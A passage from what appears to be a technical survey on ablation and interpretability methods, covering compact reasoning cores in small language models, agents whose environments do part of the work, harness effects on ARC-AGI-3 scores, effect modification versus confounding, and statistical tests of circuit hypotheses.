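A better check would be to have a different author write a second set of questions for the same ability, in a different answer format, and see whether it leads to the same weights and profile. Subtracting each weight's average importance over all ten sets would also remove some of what the sets share.

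### Whether reasoning compresses better than knowledge

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct recent case for a compact core in *VibeThinker-3B*, a report from the Chinese company Sina Weibo on a reasoning model with three billion parameters. Under their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis, reasoning with checkable answers relies on reusable operations, such as search and error correction, which a compact core can hold. Open-domain knowledge can't shrink in the same way, they argue, because it needs parameters to cover each fact and unusual case. As evidence, they compare their model with much larger ones, including DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters.

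| Benchmark | VibeThinker-3B | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME26 (competition maths) | 94.3 | 94.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 80.2 | 80.8 |
| OJBench (programming) | 38.6 | 48.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 70.2 | 82.4 |

The small model matches one more than 200 times as large on AIME, which is impressive, but the scores are the company's own. They are also close to the maximum, which may hide differences in ability. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap on GPQA-Diamond to knowledge. But the small model reaches 85% of the larger model's score there and only 80% on OJBench, which checks answers by running the code. The hypothesis predicts a small gap on OJBench, so missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

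Xu and colleagues took an existing base model trained for code and trained it intensively on maths, code and science problems, so its strengths may partly reflect that choice of subjects. Because the model was small from the start, studying it also can't show whether a large model's knowledge can be separated from its reasoning.

The other half of the hypothesis, that knowledge doesn't compress, has stronger support. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions, from well-known to very obscure. Across 93 models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation. For models of a given size, the estimated improvement over time was 0.0013 a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas a trend fitted to general benchmarks would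 predict 0.0129.

Li's explanation is that an arbitrary fact takes a minimum amount of information to store. If a university could have been founded in any of about 500 years, storing its founding year takes about 9 bits. He cites estimates that models store 2 to 3.6 bits of knowledge per parameter, so a million such dates would need roughly 2.5 to 4.5 million parameters. Better training can't reduce that number much, because the dates follow no rule that a model could learn.

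In an archived forum post, Benjamin and Lawrence found serious problems in an earlier version of Li's paper. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and the scoring code did not match the paper. Correcting these errors cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li has since changed the scoring and removed some questions. However, the lack of improvement over time held up in every check Benjamin and Lawrence ran. They also note that models of a given size have improved, often dramatically, on benchmarks such as MMLU and HumanEval, a programming test. This contrast is decent evidence that some skills compress better than rare facts, although MMLU also tests a good deal of knowledge.

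A model that needs only a very small update doesn't necessarily have a very small core. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring an eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 91% on GSM8K while training only 13 parameters, but the model still used its other eight billion. The result suggests that the model already had most of what it needed and that training only had to bring it out.

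The smallest workable size may also depend on what the model has to reason about. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* studies this by training models from scratch on artificial networks of facts and testing whether they can infer missing connections. In slides, Wang (2026) hypothesizes that the minimum size rises with the complexity of the reasoning. If that is right, a billion parameters might be enough for some kinds of reasoning and far too few for others.

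To search directly for a cognitive core, an experimenter would invent the facts needed for each problem and put them all in the prompt, so that memory couldn't help. Merullo and colleagues included one test of this kind, in which the model has to apply the rules of a made-up language. The experimenter would then remove components until reasoning failed, and repeat the search with problems from other subjects. If a core found on legal problems also worked on biological ones, that would support Karpathy's proposal. If the smallest core that handled every subject kept growing as the experimenter added subjects, Goedecke's view that reasoning depends on concrete knowledge would look more plausible.

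## Agents whose surroundings do part of the work

An ant walking home across a beach leaves a crooked track because it angles up small dunes and detours around pebbles. Herbert Simon used this example in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, and *From Simon's ant to machine learning, a parable* quotes the passage at length. Simon attributes the track's complexity to the surface of the beach, though someone who saw only the track might credit the ant with a complicated plan. He adds that another small creature with the same home might well take a very similar path.

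An agent's minimal core can therefore be small because its surroundings are helpful. Footprints record where the agent has been, a smell indicates what is nearby, and a corridor leaves only one way to go. An agent that can rely on these cues needs fewer components of its own. For example, the memory agent from earlier doesn't need either copy of its memory as long as the goal stays in view.

### A path on the ground as memory

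In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) work out when surroundings can replace memory. They call an observation an artifact if seeing it guarantees that some other observation came earlier. In their example, a reader marks her place by folding down the corner of a page, so whenever she sees the folded page, she must have seen it unfolded before. They prove that one can drop at least one observation from any history that contains an artifact without making the next observation harder to predict. If a folded page at step 5 guarantees an unfolded page at step 2, a record that includes step 5 doesn't need step 2.

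They then trained agents to find a goal on a 13 by 13 grid, where each agent saw only a small area around itself. In one version, a line on the ground marked the shortest path. A simple agent with 16 adjustable weights per action and a 4 by 4 pixel view earned more reward with the path visible than an agent with 64 weights per action and an 8 by 8 pixel view earned without it.

It is less clear that the path worked as memory. The experimenters had drawn it, and even an agent with no past to remember could follow a line to the goal. Paths that were not the shortest helped only in some cases. Martin and colleagues also report evidence for the effect in a further experiment, where the path formed as the agent moved.

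As with small language models, these agents differed in size before training began, so their results don't show which parts a larger trained agent would use. Finding that out requires lesioning the larger agent after training.

### Foraging agents with and without a position sensor

In *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (1999) lesioned agents that had evolved to look for food. The agents lived in a walled grid with food in one corner and poison scattered everywhere. An agent could sense its own cell and the three cells ahead, but it could tell food from poison only when standing on it. A network of 15 to 50 neurons controlled each agent for a life of 150 steps, and the agent's score was the food it ate minus the poison. All populations had the same task, but agents in some populations also had a sensor that gave their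 coordinates.

The successful agents of both kinds evolved two modes of behaviour. When exploring, they walked in straight lines and ignored anything to the side. When grazing, they turned to inspect nearby items and stayed within a small area. A single "command neuron" switched the agent between these modes. The agent explored wherever it was when the experimenters held this neuron on, and grazed when they held it off.

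The neuron did the same job in both kinds of agent, but in different ways. With a position sensor, it worked like a map, firing outside the food corner and staying silent inside it. Without the sensor, it worked as a short-term memory. It stopped firing when the agent ate and started again at random, about five steps later on average, so the agent kept grazing as long as it kept finding food. These agents scored far higher than the best memoryless programs the researchers could write for the same sensors.

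Aharonov-Barki and colleagues applied mean ablation to one successful agent without the position sensor, fixing each internal neuron in turn at its average activity. Only fixing the command neuron changed the score significantly. The agent could still tell food from poison after any of these lesions, because that ability used direct connections from input to output.

The agent needed other internal neurons besides the command neuron, because their combined, fluctuating activity helped to switch it back on. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues warn that one constant neuron could not replace them all. As with the backup heads in language models, the agent could do without any one of these neurons but not the whole group.

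Some of the fluctuation came from outside the network. The agents had evolved among 250 poison items, and removing them all lowered the agents' score by 10%, even though poison could only harm them. Chance encounters with poison had become part of the timer that ended each spell of grazing.

### The same agent in a different arena

Removing the poison changed the test environment of agents that had already evolved. The researchers also moved the food.

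| Change to the arena | Agent with position sensor | Agent without position sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Food moved to the middle of the northern wall | Still grazes in the old corner; score near zero | Grazes where the food now is |
| Food in two separate zones | Grazes only in the old corner | Grazes in one zone, leaves, and finds the other |

In the original arena, the command neurons of both kinds of agent were quiet in the food corner and active elsewhere. Someone who recorded them only in that arena could easily mistake the memory for a map. Moving the food revealed the difference. Nothing inside the agents had changed, so the new behaviour was due entirely to the new arena.

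The comparison between the two kinds of agent is harder to interpret. Agents with the position sensor had it while they evolved and when the researchers tested them, so differences between the two kinds reflect both the agents' evolved structure and the information available during the test.

A lesion test in the altered arena could also be misleading. The agent with the position sensor scores almost nothing there even when intact, so removing its command neuron could hardly lower the score, and the neuron would look dispensable even though it was still controlling the agent's behaviour. As with a new answer format, the experimenter should test the intact agent first.

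### What the training environment builds

One can isolate the effect of the training environment by training agents in different environments and giving them all the same test. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2024) does this with a maze in which a pink wall blocks a shortcut to the goal. Each agent trained with the wall missing in a fixed share of episodes, and this share varied between agents. All agents were then tested from the same 50 starting positions, once with the shortcut open and once with it closed.

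Every agent soon learned the longer route. By the end of training, agents that had the shortcut open in 10% of episodes took it about half the time when it was open, while those that had it open in at least 30% of episodes almost always took it.

The training environment also affected what the agents' networks represented. In all of the networks, individual nodes became sensitive to the agent's location early in training, and this sensitivity then changed little. Sensitivity to the pink wall took longer to develop. Agents that usually trained with the shortcut closed saw the wall most often, and early in training they kept more of their sensitivity to it. Agents that saw the wall less but used the shortcut more eventually became more sensitive to it. Liu and Borisyuk conclude that using a landmark to choose a route strengthens the network's representation of it more than seeing it often does.

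This measure compares a node's activity in trials with and without the wall, but an agent that takes the shortcut also moves differently in the two conditions. Some of the apparent sensitivity to the wall may therefore reflect the agent's route. Liu and Borisyuk recorded the nodes but did not lesion them, so their results don't show whether the agents needed the wall-sensitive ones.

*Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (Wispinski, Stone and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that changed the training environment and others that changed the agent's design. The agents watched dots drift left or right amid varying amounts of random motion, and decided which way the dots were moving and when to answer. The researchers calculated that an agent using only one time step of motion could get 80.3% of trials right. The standard agents had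 a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next. Units in this layer gradually accumulated evidence before an answer, much as neurons do in monkeys performing the same task.

| Change made before training | Accuracy on the test | How the agents seem to decide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | Add up evidence over time |
| All random motion removed from the training trials | Not significantly different from 80.3% | No sign of using more than one step |
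| Recurrent layer replaced by an ordinary one | Significantly above 80.3% | Wait for one unusually clear step |

Removing the noise isolates the effect of the training environment, because the network design stayed the same. These agents had a recurrent layer that could have accumulated evidence, but nothing in their training made that worthwhile. A search for their minimal core would probably find no accumulator, because training had never built one.

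Removing recurrence changed what the network could learn but left the environment the same. The new agents learned faster than the standard ones, and their accuracy and response times varied with trial difficulty in a similar way. The difference showed only in their internal activity, where the evidence appeared in a single step just before the answer instead of building up. The environment makes this strategy possible because the dots keep moving until the agent answers or time runs out, so an agent without an accumulator can wait for a clear moment. If the display lasted only a few steps, waiting would be less useful and memory would probably matter more.

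Wispinski and colleagues call both changes ablations, but they trained new agents each time. The result without recurrence shows that an agent can do well on this task without accumulating evidence, but not that an agent trained to accumulate evidence could still do well if someone disabled its recurrent layer after training. Such an agent might do badly, because it would never have learned to wait for a clear step.

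The size of the world can also affect what an agent needs. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained agents to find food and water and avoid predators in arenas they could see only through a small window. Some agents had the additional objective of predicting their position relative to where they started. Dropping this objective lowered performance in large arenas but not in small ones. Without it, the researchers also could not read an agent's position from its recurrent state any better than chance.

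An agent doesn't seem to need a good estimate of its position in an arena too small to get lost in. However, the comparison uses training curves, so the arena size appears to have changed in training and testing together. Agents in small arenas may never have formed the estimate, or they may have formed some version of it but not needed it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could distinguish these possibilities by training an agent in a large arena and testing it in a small one.

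### Erasing a plan between moves

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues lesioned a single trained Sokoban agent in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Its network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, a high number on a square means the agent or a box will later move from that square in a particular direction. Together these channels hold the agent's plan. The other 37 mostly hold short-term information, such as the next move.

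Deleting a channel would also have removed calculations based on the current board. The researchers instead set only the channel's stored value to zero at each step and let the network recompute the channel from its current input. The channel kept working but couldn't carry anything over from earlier steps.

| Channels whose memory was erased | Drop in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
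| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

The last row shows that the path channels matter much more than the others even when the experimenters erase equally many.

The size of the drop is interesting because a Sokoban player can see the whole board at every step. The board shows where every box is, but it doesn't show the plan, which the network needs time to work out. Taufeeque and colleagues cite an earlier finding that showing this kind of network the first board ten times before its first move raised the solve rate by 4.7%. On levels that need only a few pushes, the agent might work out a new plan at every step, so its memory could look dispensable. The reported drops come from levels of medium difficulty, so they don't show whether this happens on easier ones.

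Larger boards can require longer plans. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40 by 40 level by multiplying by 1.4 the weights that extend its plans. The network therefore already contained a mechanism that could handle longer paths once strengthened. This result on one level doesn't show how reliably the adjustment works.

In agents, the result of a lesion can also depend on which outcomes the experimenter counts. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) disabled groups of parameters in trained agents by setting each parameter to −50. In environments with moving obstacles, the agents succeeded less often, but the share of their actions that ended in failure did not rise. The lesion reduced movement along one axis, which probably kept the agents away from both goals and obstacles. Counting only failures would have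 made the module look unnecessary. Reversing the signs of the parameters instead did much more harm, because the agents moved the wrong way.

### The harness around a language model

When a language model acts as an agent, its surroundings include the harness, which is the software that shows the model what is happening, carries out its actions and controls how much of its earlier work it sees again. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that an agent must learn to play without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the same model on two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories (compaction).

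The best scores were 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. These came from different reasoning-effort settings, so a fairer comparison would use the same setting on both.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, changing the software around the model raised its score by 36 percentage points. The model could evidently do far more with access to its earlier reasoning and a condensed history than it did on the Standard harness.

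OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every move. This is OpenAI's explanation of its own model's low score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra make it more credible.

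The effect resembles the Sokoban lesion, because in both cases the agent loses what it worked out on earlier moves. But Taufeeque and colleagues erased numbers inside a network, and the harness only withheld text from an intact model. The Astra result is therefore not an ablation of the model and doesn't show which heads, neurons or layers the model needs. It also can't show how much of the gain came from preserved reasoning and how much from compaction, because the Provider Adapter supplies both.

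The training environment may also explain part of the result. OpenAI says that its models train with their earlier reasoning available, and that long conversations continue from a summary. The Standard harness removes something the model could rely on throughout training. A model trained with only written notes might see a smaller drop in performance under that harness, even if it were no better at the games.

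The harness also changes how much the model's reasoning seems to matter. Reducing reasoning effort from maximum to none lowered Astra's score by 27.5 percentage points on the Standard harness but by only 1.9 on the Provider Adapter. An experimenter who used only the Provider Adapter might conclude that the games require almost no extended reasoning. However, the Provider Adapter scores are so close to 100% that they leave little room for differences, and the Standard scores don't rise consistently with effort, since low effort did worse than none.

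Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the improvement is 55 percentage points instead of 92. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score. It uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with its developer's memory features.

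A harness can take over computation as well as memory. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, the model wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. In this setup, Astra's minimal core would have to include whatever writes the programs, but it could leave out components the model would otherwise use to find its way through the maze.

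## Separating the model's part from the environment's part

If an ablation does no harm on one test and severe harm on another, "confounded" is usually the wrong word for the result. The right word matters because it determines which further experiment would help.

### Confounding and effect modification

Confounding means crediting a difference to one factor when another factor varied along with it. For example, people who take vitamins may also exercise more, so comparing them with people who don't take vitamins mixes up the effects of the two habits. An environment can't confound the effect of an ablation measured within it, because the experimenter runs the same model on the same prompts with and without a component and changes nothing else. The replacement value may do harm of its own, which Li and Janson call spoofing, but that harm is part of the intervention rather than a separate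 factor.

Epidemiologists would call a difference in an ablation's effect between environments effect modification. *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification* (VanderWeele, 2009) defines this as the effect of one intervention differing between groups. In interaction, by contrast, the joint effect of two interventions differs from the sum of their separate effects. In one of the paper's examples, a drug affects blood pressure differently in people with different hair colours, because hair colour is associated with a gene that affects the response. Hair colour therefore modifies the drug's effect, even though dyeing someone's hair would not change their response to the drug.

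The same can happen with prompts. Suppose an ablation does more harm on long prompts than on short ones, and most of the long prompts are legal documents. Prompt length then modifies the effect, but the cause could be the legal language. To find out, the experimenter has to intervene on length as well, for instance by adding filler sentences to the short prompts. Similarly, VanderWeele points out that assigning a drug at random in a clinical trial removes confounding from the effect of the drug, but not from the effect of the variable that defines the subgroups.

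Comparing groups can also hide an interaction. In another of VanderWeele's examples, a diet drug lowers children's weight by 12 units if researchers make every child exercise, and by 7 if they let none exercise. Yet the drug lowers weight by 10 units both in children who already exercise and in those who don't. The children who exercise also eat more sugar, which weakens the drug just enough to cancel the difference.

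His definition also requires that the intervention doesn't affect the grouping variable. This is easy to get wrong with agents and written answers. An ablated agent may never reach the food, and an ablated language model may write shorter answers. If the experimenter groups trials by whether the agent found food, or prompts by the length of the answer, the ablation itself changes which trials or prompts are in each group. It is safer to group trials by the arena's setup and prompts by their wording.

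### Where confounding does arise

Confounding becomes a problem when researchers compare capabilities. Suppose an ablation lowers accuracy by 0.30 on a written maths test and by 0.02 on a multiple-choice history test. The tests differ in both subject and format, so the larger drop in maths doesn't show that the component is mainly for maths. Testing both subjects in both formats would separate the two effects.

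| Change in accuracy | Multiple choice | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| History | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Maths | −0.03 | −0.30 |

Changing the subject makes a difference of 0.01 or 0.02, while changing the format makes one of 0.26 or 0.27, so the component mostly helps the model write answers. Song and colleagues avoided confounding subject with format by asking the same MMLU questions in several formats. In *TELL-TALE*, the maths tests required much longer answers than the science tests, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of subject from that of answer length.

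Difficulty and length need the same treatment, but the experimenter can't always vary one alone. For example, harder maths problems usually have longer solutions. The experimenter can still compare hard and easy problems with solutions of similar length, although such problems may be unusual in other ways.

### Every ablation in every environment

A crossed design tests every ablation in every environment, including the intact model. The effect of removing a set of components C in environment E is

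Δ(C, E) = score without C in E − score of the intact model in E

and the interaction between the ablation and the two environments is

Δ(C, E₂) − Δ(C, E₁)

The following table uses invented accuracies.

| Model | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| C removed | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Effect of removing C | −0.02 | −0.50 |

The interaction is −0.50 − (−0.02) = −0.48. Someone would probably discard C after testing only environment 1, but would call it essential after testing only environment 2.

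The average effect depends on how the benchmark mixes the environments. It is −0.26 if each environment supplies half of the prompts. If environment 1 supplies 95% of them, the average is 0.95 × (−0.02) + 0.05 × (−0.50), or −0.044, and C would pass as removable with a tolerance of 0.05. Both averages are correct, but they don't describe what C does in either environment.

Removing any component may also do more harm in environment 2, so the design needs a control ablation. Suppose removing random components of the same number and type lowers accuracy by 0.01 in environment 1 and by 0.10 in environment 2. Subtracting these losses leaves effects of −0.01 and −0.40, so the interaction specific to C is −0.39.

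An interaction is the difference between an ablation's effects in two environments. It is harder to measure than either effect alone because its error combines the errors of both. With 200 prompts per environment, if the ablation switches one answer in five between right and wrong, each effect has a standard error of about 0.03. The interaction then has a standard error of about 0.045, so an experiment of this size could easily miss an interaction of 0.05.

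Li and Subramani used a crossed design when they removed the circuit for each of six tasks and tested the model on all six. They defined a circuit's specificity gap for a task A as

accuracy lost on A without A's circuit − average accuracy lost on A without another task's circuit

This compares different ablations on the same task, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain why removing a task's own circuit does more harm than removing another task's. The difference in harm was small for circuits made of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, but much larger for circuits made of single neurons.

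The neuron circuits distinguished the tasks, unlike the circuits of heads and blocks, but they varied much more from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani built each task's circuit from components that appeared in the circuits of at least half of the individual prompts. With EAP-IG, the gradient-based search method, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of a single prompt's circuit at the level of heads and blocks, but only 3.9% at the level of neurons. The environment can therefore affect the result within a single task as well as between tasks.

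### Accuracy and log-odds

Whether there is an interaction can depend on how the experimenter measures the effect. VanderWeele notes that effect modification can be present on one scale and absent on another. For example, if an ablation lowers accuracy from 0.98 to 0.95 in one environment and from 0.70 to 0.475 in another, the losses in accuracy are 0.03 and 0.225. When accuracy p is converted to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), the loss is about 0.947 in both environments.

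| | Before | After | Change in accuracy | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.03 | 3.89 to 2.94, or −0.95 |
| Environment 2 | 0.70 | 0.475 | −0.225 | 0.85 to −0.10, or −0.95 |

In log-odds the two effects are equal, so there is no interaction.

This could happen in a language model. Suppose the ablation lowers the right answer's lead by 0.95 on every prompt in both environments. Few answers change in the first environment, where most leads are large, but many more right answers become wrong in the second, where many leads are small. (The figures match exactly if the leads follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve similar to the normal one.) The component contributes the same amount in both environments, and the difference in errors comes from the size of the leads.

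Accuracy is the right scale for an engineer who wants to know how many more answers will be wrong. Log-odds or the average lead is usually better for a claim about how much a component contributes to the computation. An interaction is more convincing if it appears on both scales. The interaction in the example with C does, because the log-odds fall by 0.20 in environment 1 and by 2.23 in environment 2.

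Some interactions appear on every scale. If an ablation lowers the score in one environment and raises it in another, no change of scale can make the two effects equal. The same is true if the effect is exactly zero in one environment but not in the other, as with removing both copies of the memory agent's memory. However, a measured zero is weak evidence of no effect when the intact model scores close to 100% or to chance, because the test may not be able to detect a change.

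### When an effect carries over

Researchers in medicine and social science have a similar problem when they apply a result to people outside the study. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) describes the usual distinction between generalisability, which is whether a result holds in the population the sample came from, and transportability, which is whether it holds in a different population. For a circuit, held-out prompts from the same source test generalisability, and a transfer test checks transportability.

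The standard theory of transportability assumes that the two populations have the same variables, causal connections and meaning for each intervention. They differ only in some mechanisms that the researcher can identify. Ablation experiments fit these assumptions better than medical experiments do, because the trained model is exactly the same in every environment. For a language model without tools, changing the environment mainly means changing the prompts and the scoring.

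If two environments differ only in how often each kind of prompt z occurs, one can predict the effect in the new environment from the old one:

effect in the new environment = Σ (share of z in the new environment × effect measured on z)

This is how −0.02 and −0.50 gave −0.044 for one mixture and −0.26 for another. The formula requires measuring the effect on every kind of prompt in the new environment, so results from environment 1 alone can't predict the effect in a mixture that includes environment 2. The formula also fails if prompts of the same kind differ between the environments in a way that changes the effect, such as in length.

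It is often unclear which differences between prompts matter. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* lists as an open question whether criteria of this kind can predict in advance which prompts a model edit will affect. For now, testing the ablation in the new environment is safer than relying on a prediction.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

A crossed design may show that a component is needed for one task and for none of the others tested, which seems to suggest that the component is specialized for that task. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this kind of inference on a system that engineers fully understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor nearly identical to the one in the Atari game console, running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled each of the processor's 3,510 transistors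 in turn and checked whether each game still started.

| Result of removing the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still work | 1,565 |
| No game works | 1,560 |
| One or two games fail | 385 |

Some transistors were necessary for only one game, so a neuroscientist might conclude that one of them is a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as part of an addition, that are not specific to any game. They also expect that the results would not generalize to other games.

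A general-purpose part can be necessary for only one game if the others happen not to use it. For example, a transistor that handles the highest digit in an addition matters only to a game that adds large numbers. If Donkey Kong were the only one of the three tested games that did this, only Donkey Kong would need the transistor, even though the transistor isn't specialized for that game.

The 1,565 transistors that seemed unnecessary make up 45% of the chip. Many of them probably do something for other programs, since three games are unlikely to use everything a general-purpose processor can do. The experiment also removed one transistor at a time, so it couldn't show whether any of them had backups.

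Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the processor performed the same operation at every step. The equivalent for a language model is to write prompts that require one operation and as little else as possible. The experimenter can then check whether a component supposedly specialized for one task also matters in other tasks that require the same operation. If a "maths" component is equally necessary for copying numbers from a table, it probably isn't specialized for maths.

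### Double dissociation

If a lesion impairs reading but not speech, reading may simply be harder and so more sensitive to any damage. Neuropsychologists have therefore traditionally looked for the stronger evidence of a double dissociation, in which another lesion impairs speech but not reading. Difficulty alone can't explain both results, so researchers have often taken them as evidence of separate modules.

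But two tasks can show a double dissociation without separate modules. Suppose components X and Y both contribute to both tasks, and each task succeeds if its total signal is at least 0.5.

| Components working | Signal for task 1 | Signal for task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0 | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 |
| Only Y (X removed) | 0.3, fails | 0.7, succeeds |
| Only X (Y removed) | 0.7, succeeds | 0.3, fails |

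If X is removed, the model fails task 1 but still succeeds at task 2, and removing Y has the opposite effect. An experimenter who saw only successes and failures would conclude that each task has its own component. Measuring the signal would show that both components contribute to both tasks.

David Plaut's 1995 paper *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* describes a double dissociation in a trained network. The network read words by way of their meaning and had no separate parts for concrete and abstract words. Damage to one set of connections impaired reading of abstract words more, while severe damage to another set impaired reading of concrete words more. The second set refined a rough first version of a word's meaning, and the network relied on it more for concrete words because their meanings were richer in the model. The two sets had different functions, but neither was dedicated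 to one kind of word. Plaut also warned against drawing conclusions from single cases, because lesions of equal size could have quite different effects.

In the control experiment in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, removing late attention heads damaged copying, and removing late feed-forward blocks damaged memorized answers. This shows that the two rules depend on these components to different degrees, as the control required, but not that the heads do nothing for memorized answers. Partially removing the heads or measuring the right answer's lead over the alternatives might reveal a contribution too small to change the answer.

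### Several valid circuits for one network

Even in a single environment, the experiment's results may fit more than one explanation. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether circuits are identifiable. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that gave the right answer on every input.

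They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning a logical operation, such as AND or OR, to each neuron. An average of 536 interpretations fitted each circuit, giving about 45,500 explanations in total for a network that computes a very simple function. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network could be running them. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

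The figure of 85 overstates the problem for minimal cores because Méloux and colleagues counted every circuit that works, counting a small circuit again when an unnecessary neuron is added to it. They argue that choosing the smallest circuit wouldn't solve the problem, because it would be odd to reject a quite different explanation for having one more neuron. That objection is fair if the aim is to find out what the network does, but a search for the fewest components that suffice has to take size into account.

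As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. The researchers also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They acknowledge that this result doesn't show how common the problem is in large language models, because these layers had only a few neurons each.

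He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, found a less discouraging result in GPT-2-sized models. They called a set of attention heads sufficient if copying the heads' activations from another prompt usually made the model give that prompt's answer. In each of five models that differed only in their random starting weights, the smallest sufficient set for the indirect-object task was unique and contained two heads. The original GPT-2 Small needed three. The rest of the model kept running during the test, so the heads carry the answer but may not be able to compute it alone.

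The search method adds to the uncertainty in larger models. Li and Subramani found circuits for the same tasks with EAP-IG and with RelP, which replaces the gradient with a different measure of influence. Changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. At the level of heads and blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

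How much this matters depends on what the circuit is for. An engineer who wants to delete components can use any circuit that works. Someone who wants to predict the model's behavior after an edit may also accept any explanation that predicts it correctly, a position Méloux and colleagues call pragmatic. The problem is more serious for someone who claims to have found the mechanism, because they need evidence against the other candidates, such as the result of an intervention for which the candidates' predictions differ.

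### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned some common claims about circuits into statistical tests. Three of them are deliberately strict:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other. The circuit has to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
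- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the score of the remaining model should carry no information about the score of the full model.
- Minimality: every connection in the circuit should matter more than an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing part of them.

They applied the tests to four published circuits and to two circuits in models whose weights came from a compiler, so the correct circuits were known.

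| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Despite these failures, the published indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so they aren't arbitrary. But they were larger than necessary. Removing about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object circuit, or about 50% from the greater-than circuit, had little effect on that circuit's faithfulness.

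The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outperforms the model but ignores by how much. A circuit therefore fails if it is slightly worse than the model on every prompt, but passes if it is much better on half the prompts and much worse on the other half. It is best to use the test together with a measure of how far the circuit's output is from the model's on each prompt.

A circuit can also pass the equivalence and independence tests because the sample is too small. It passes unless the data show a clear violation, and a small sample is less likely to show one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these tests miss a real violation. Their more flexible tests don't have this weakness, because a circuit passes them only if it does significantly better than random circuits, or if removing it does significantly more harm than removing random ones.

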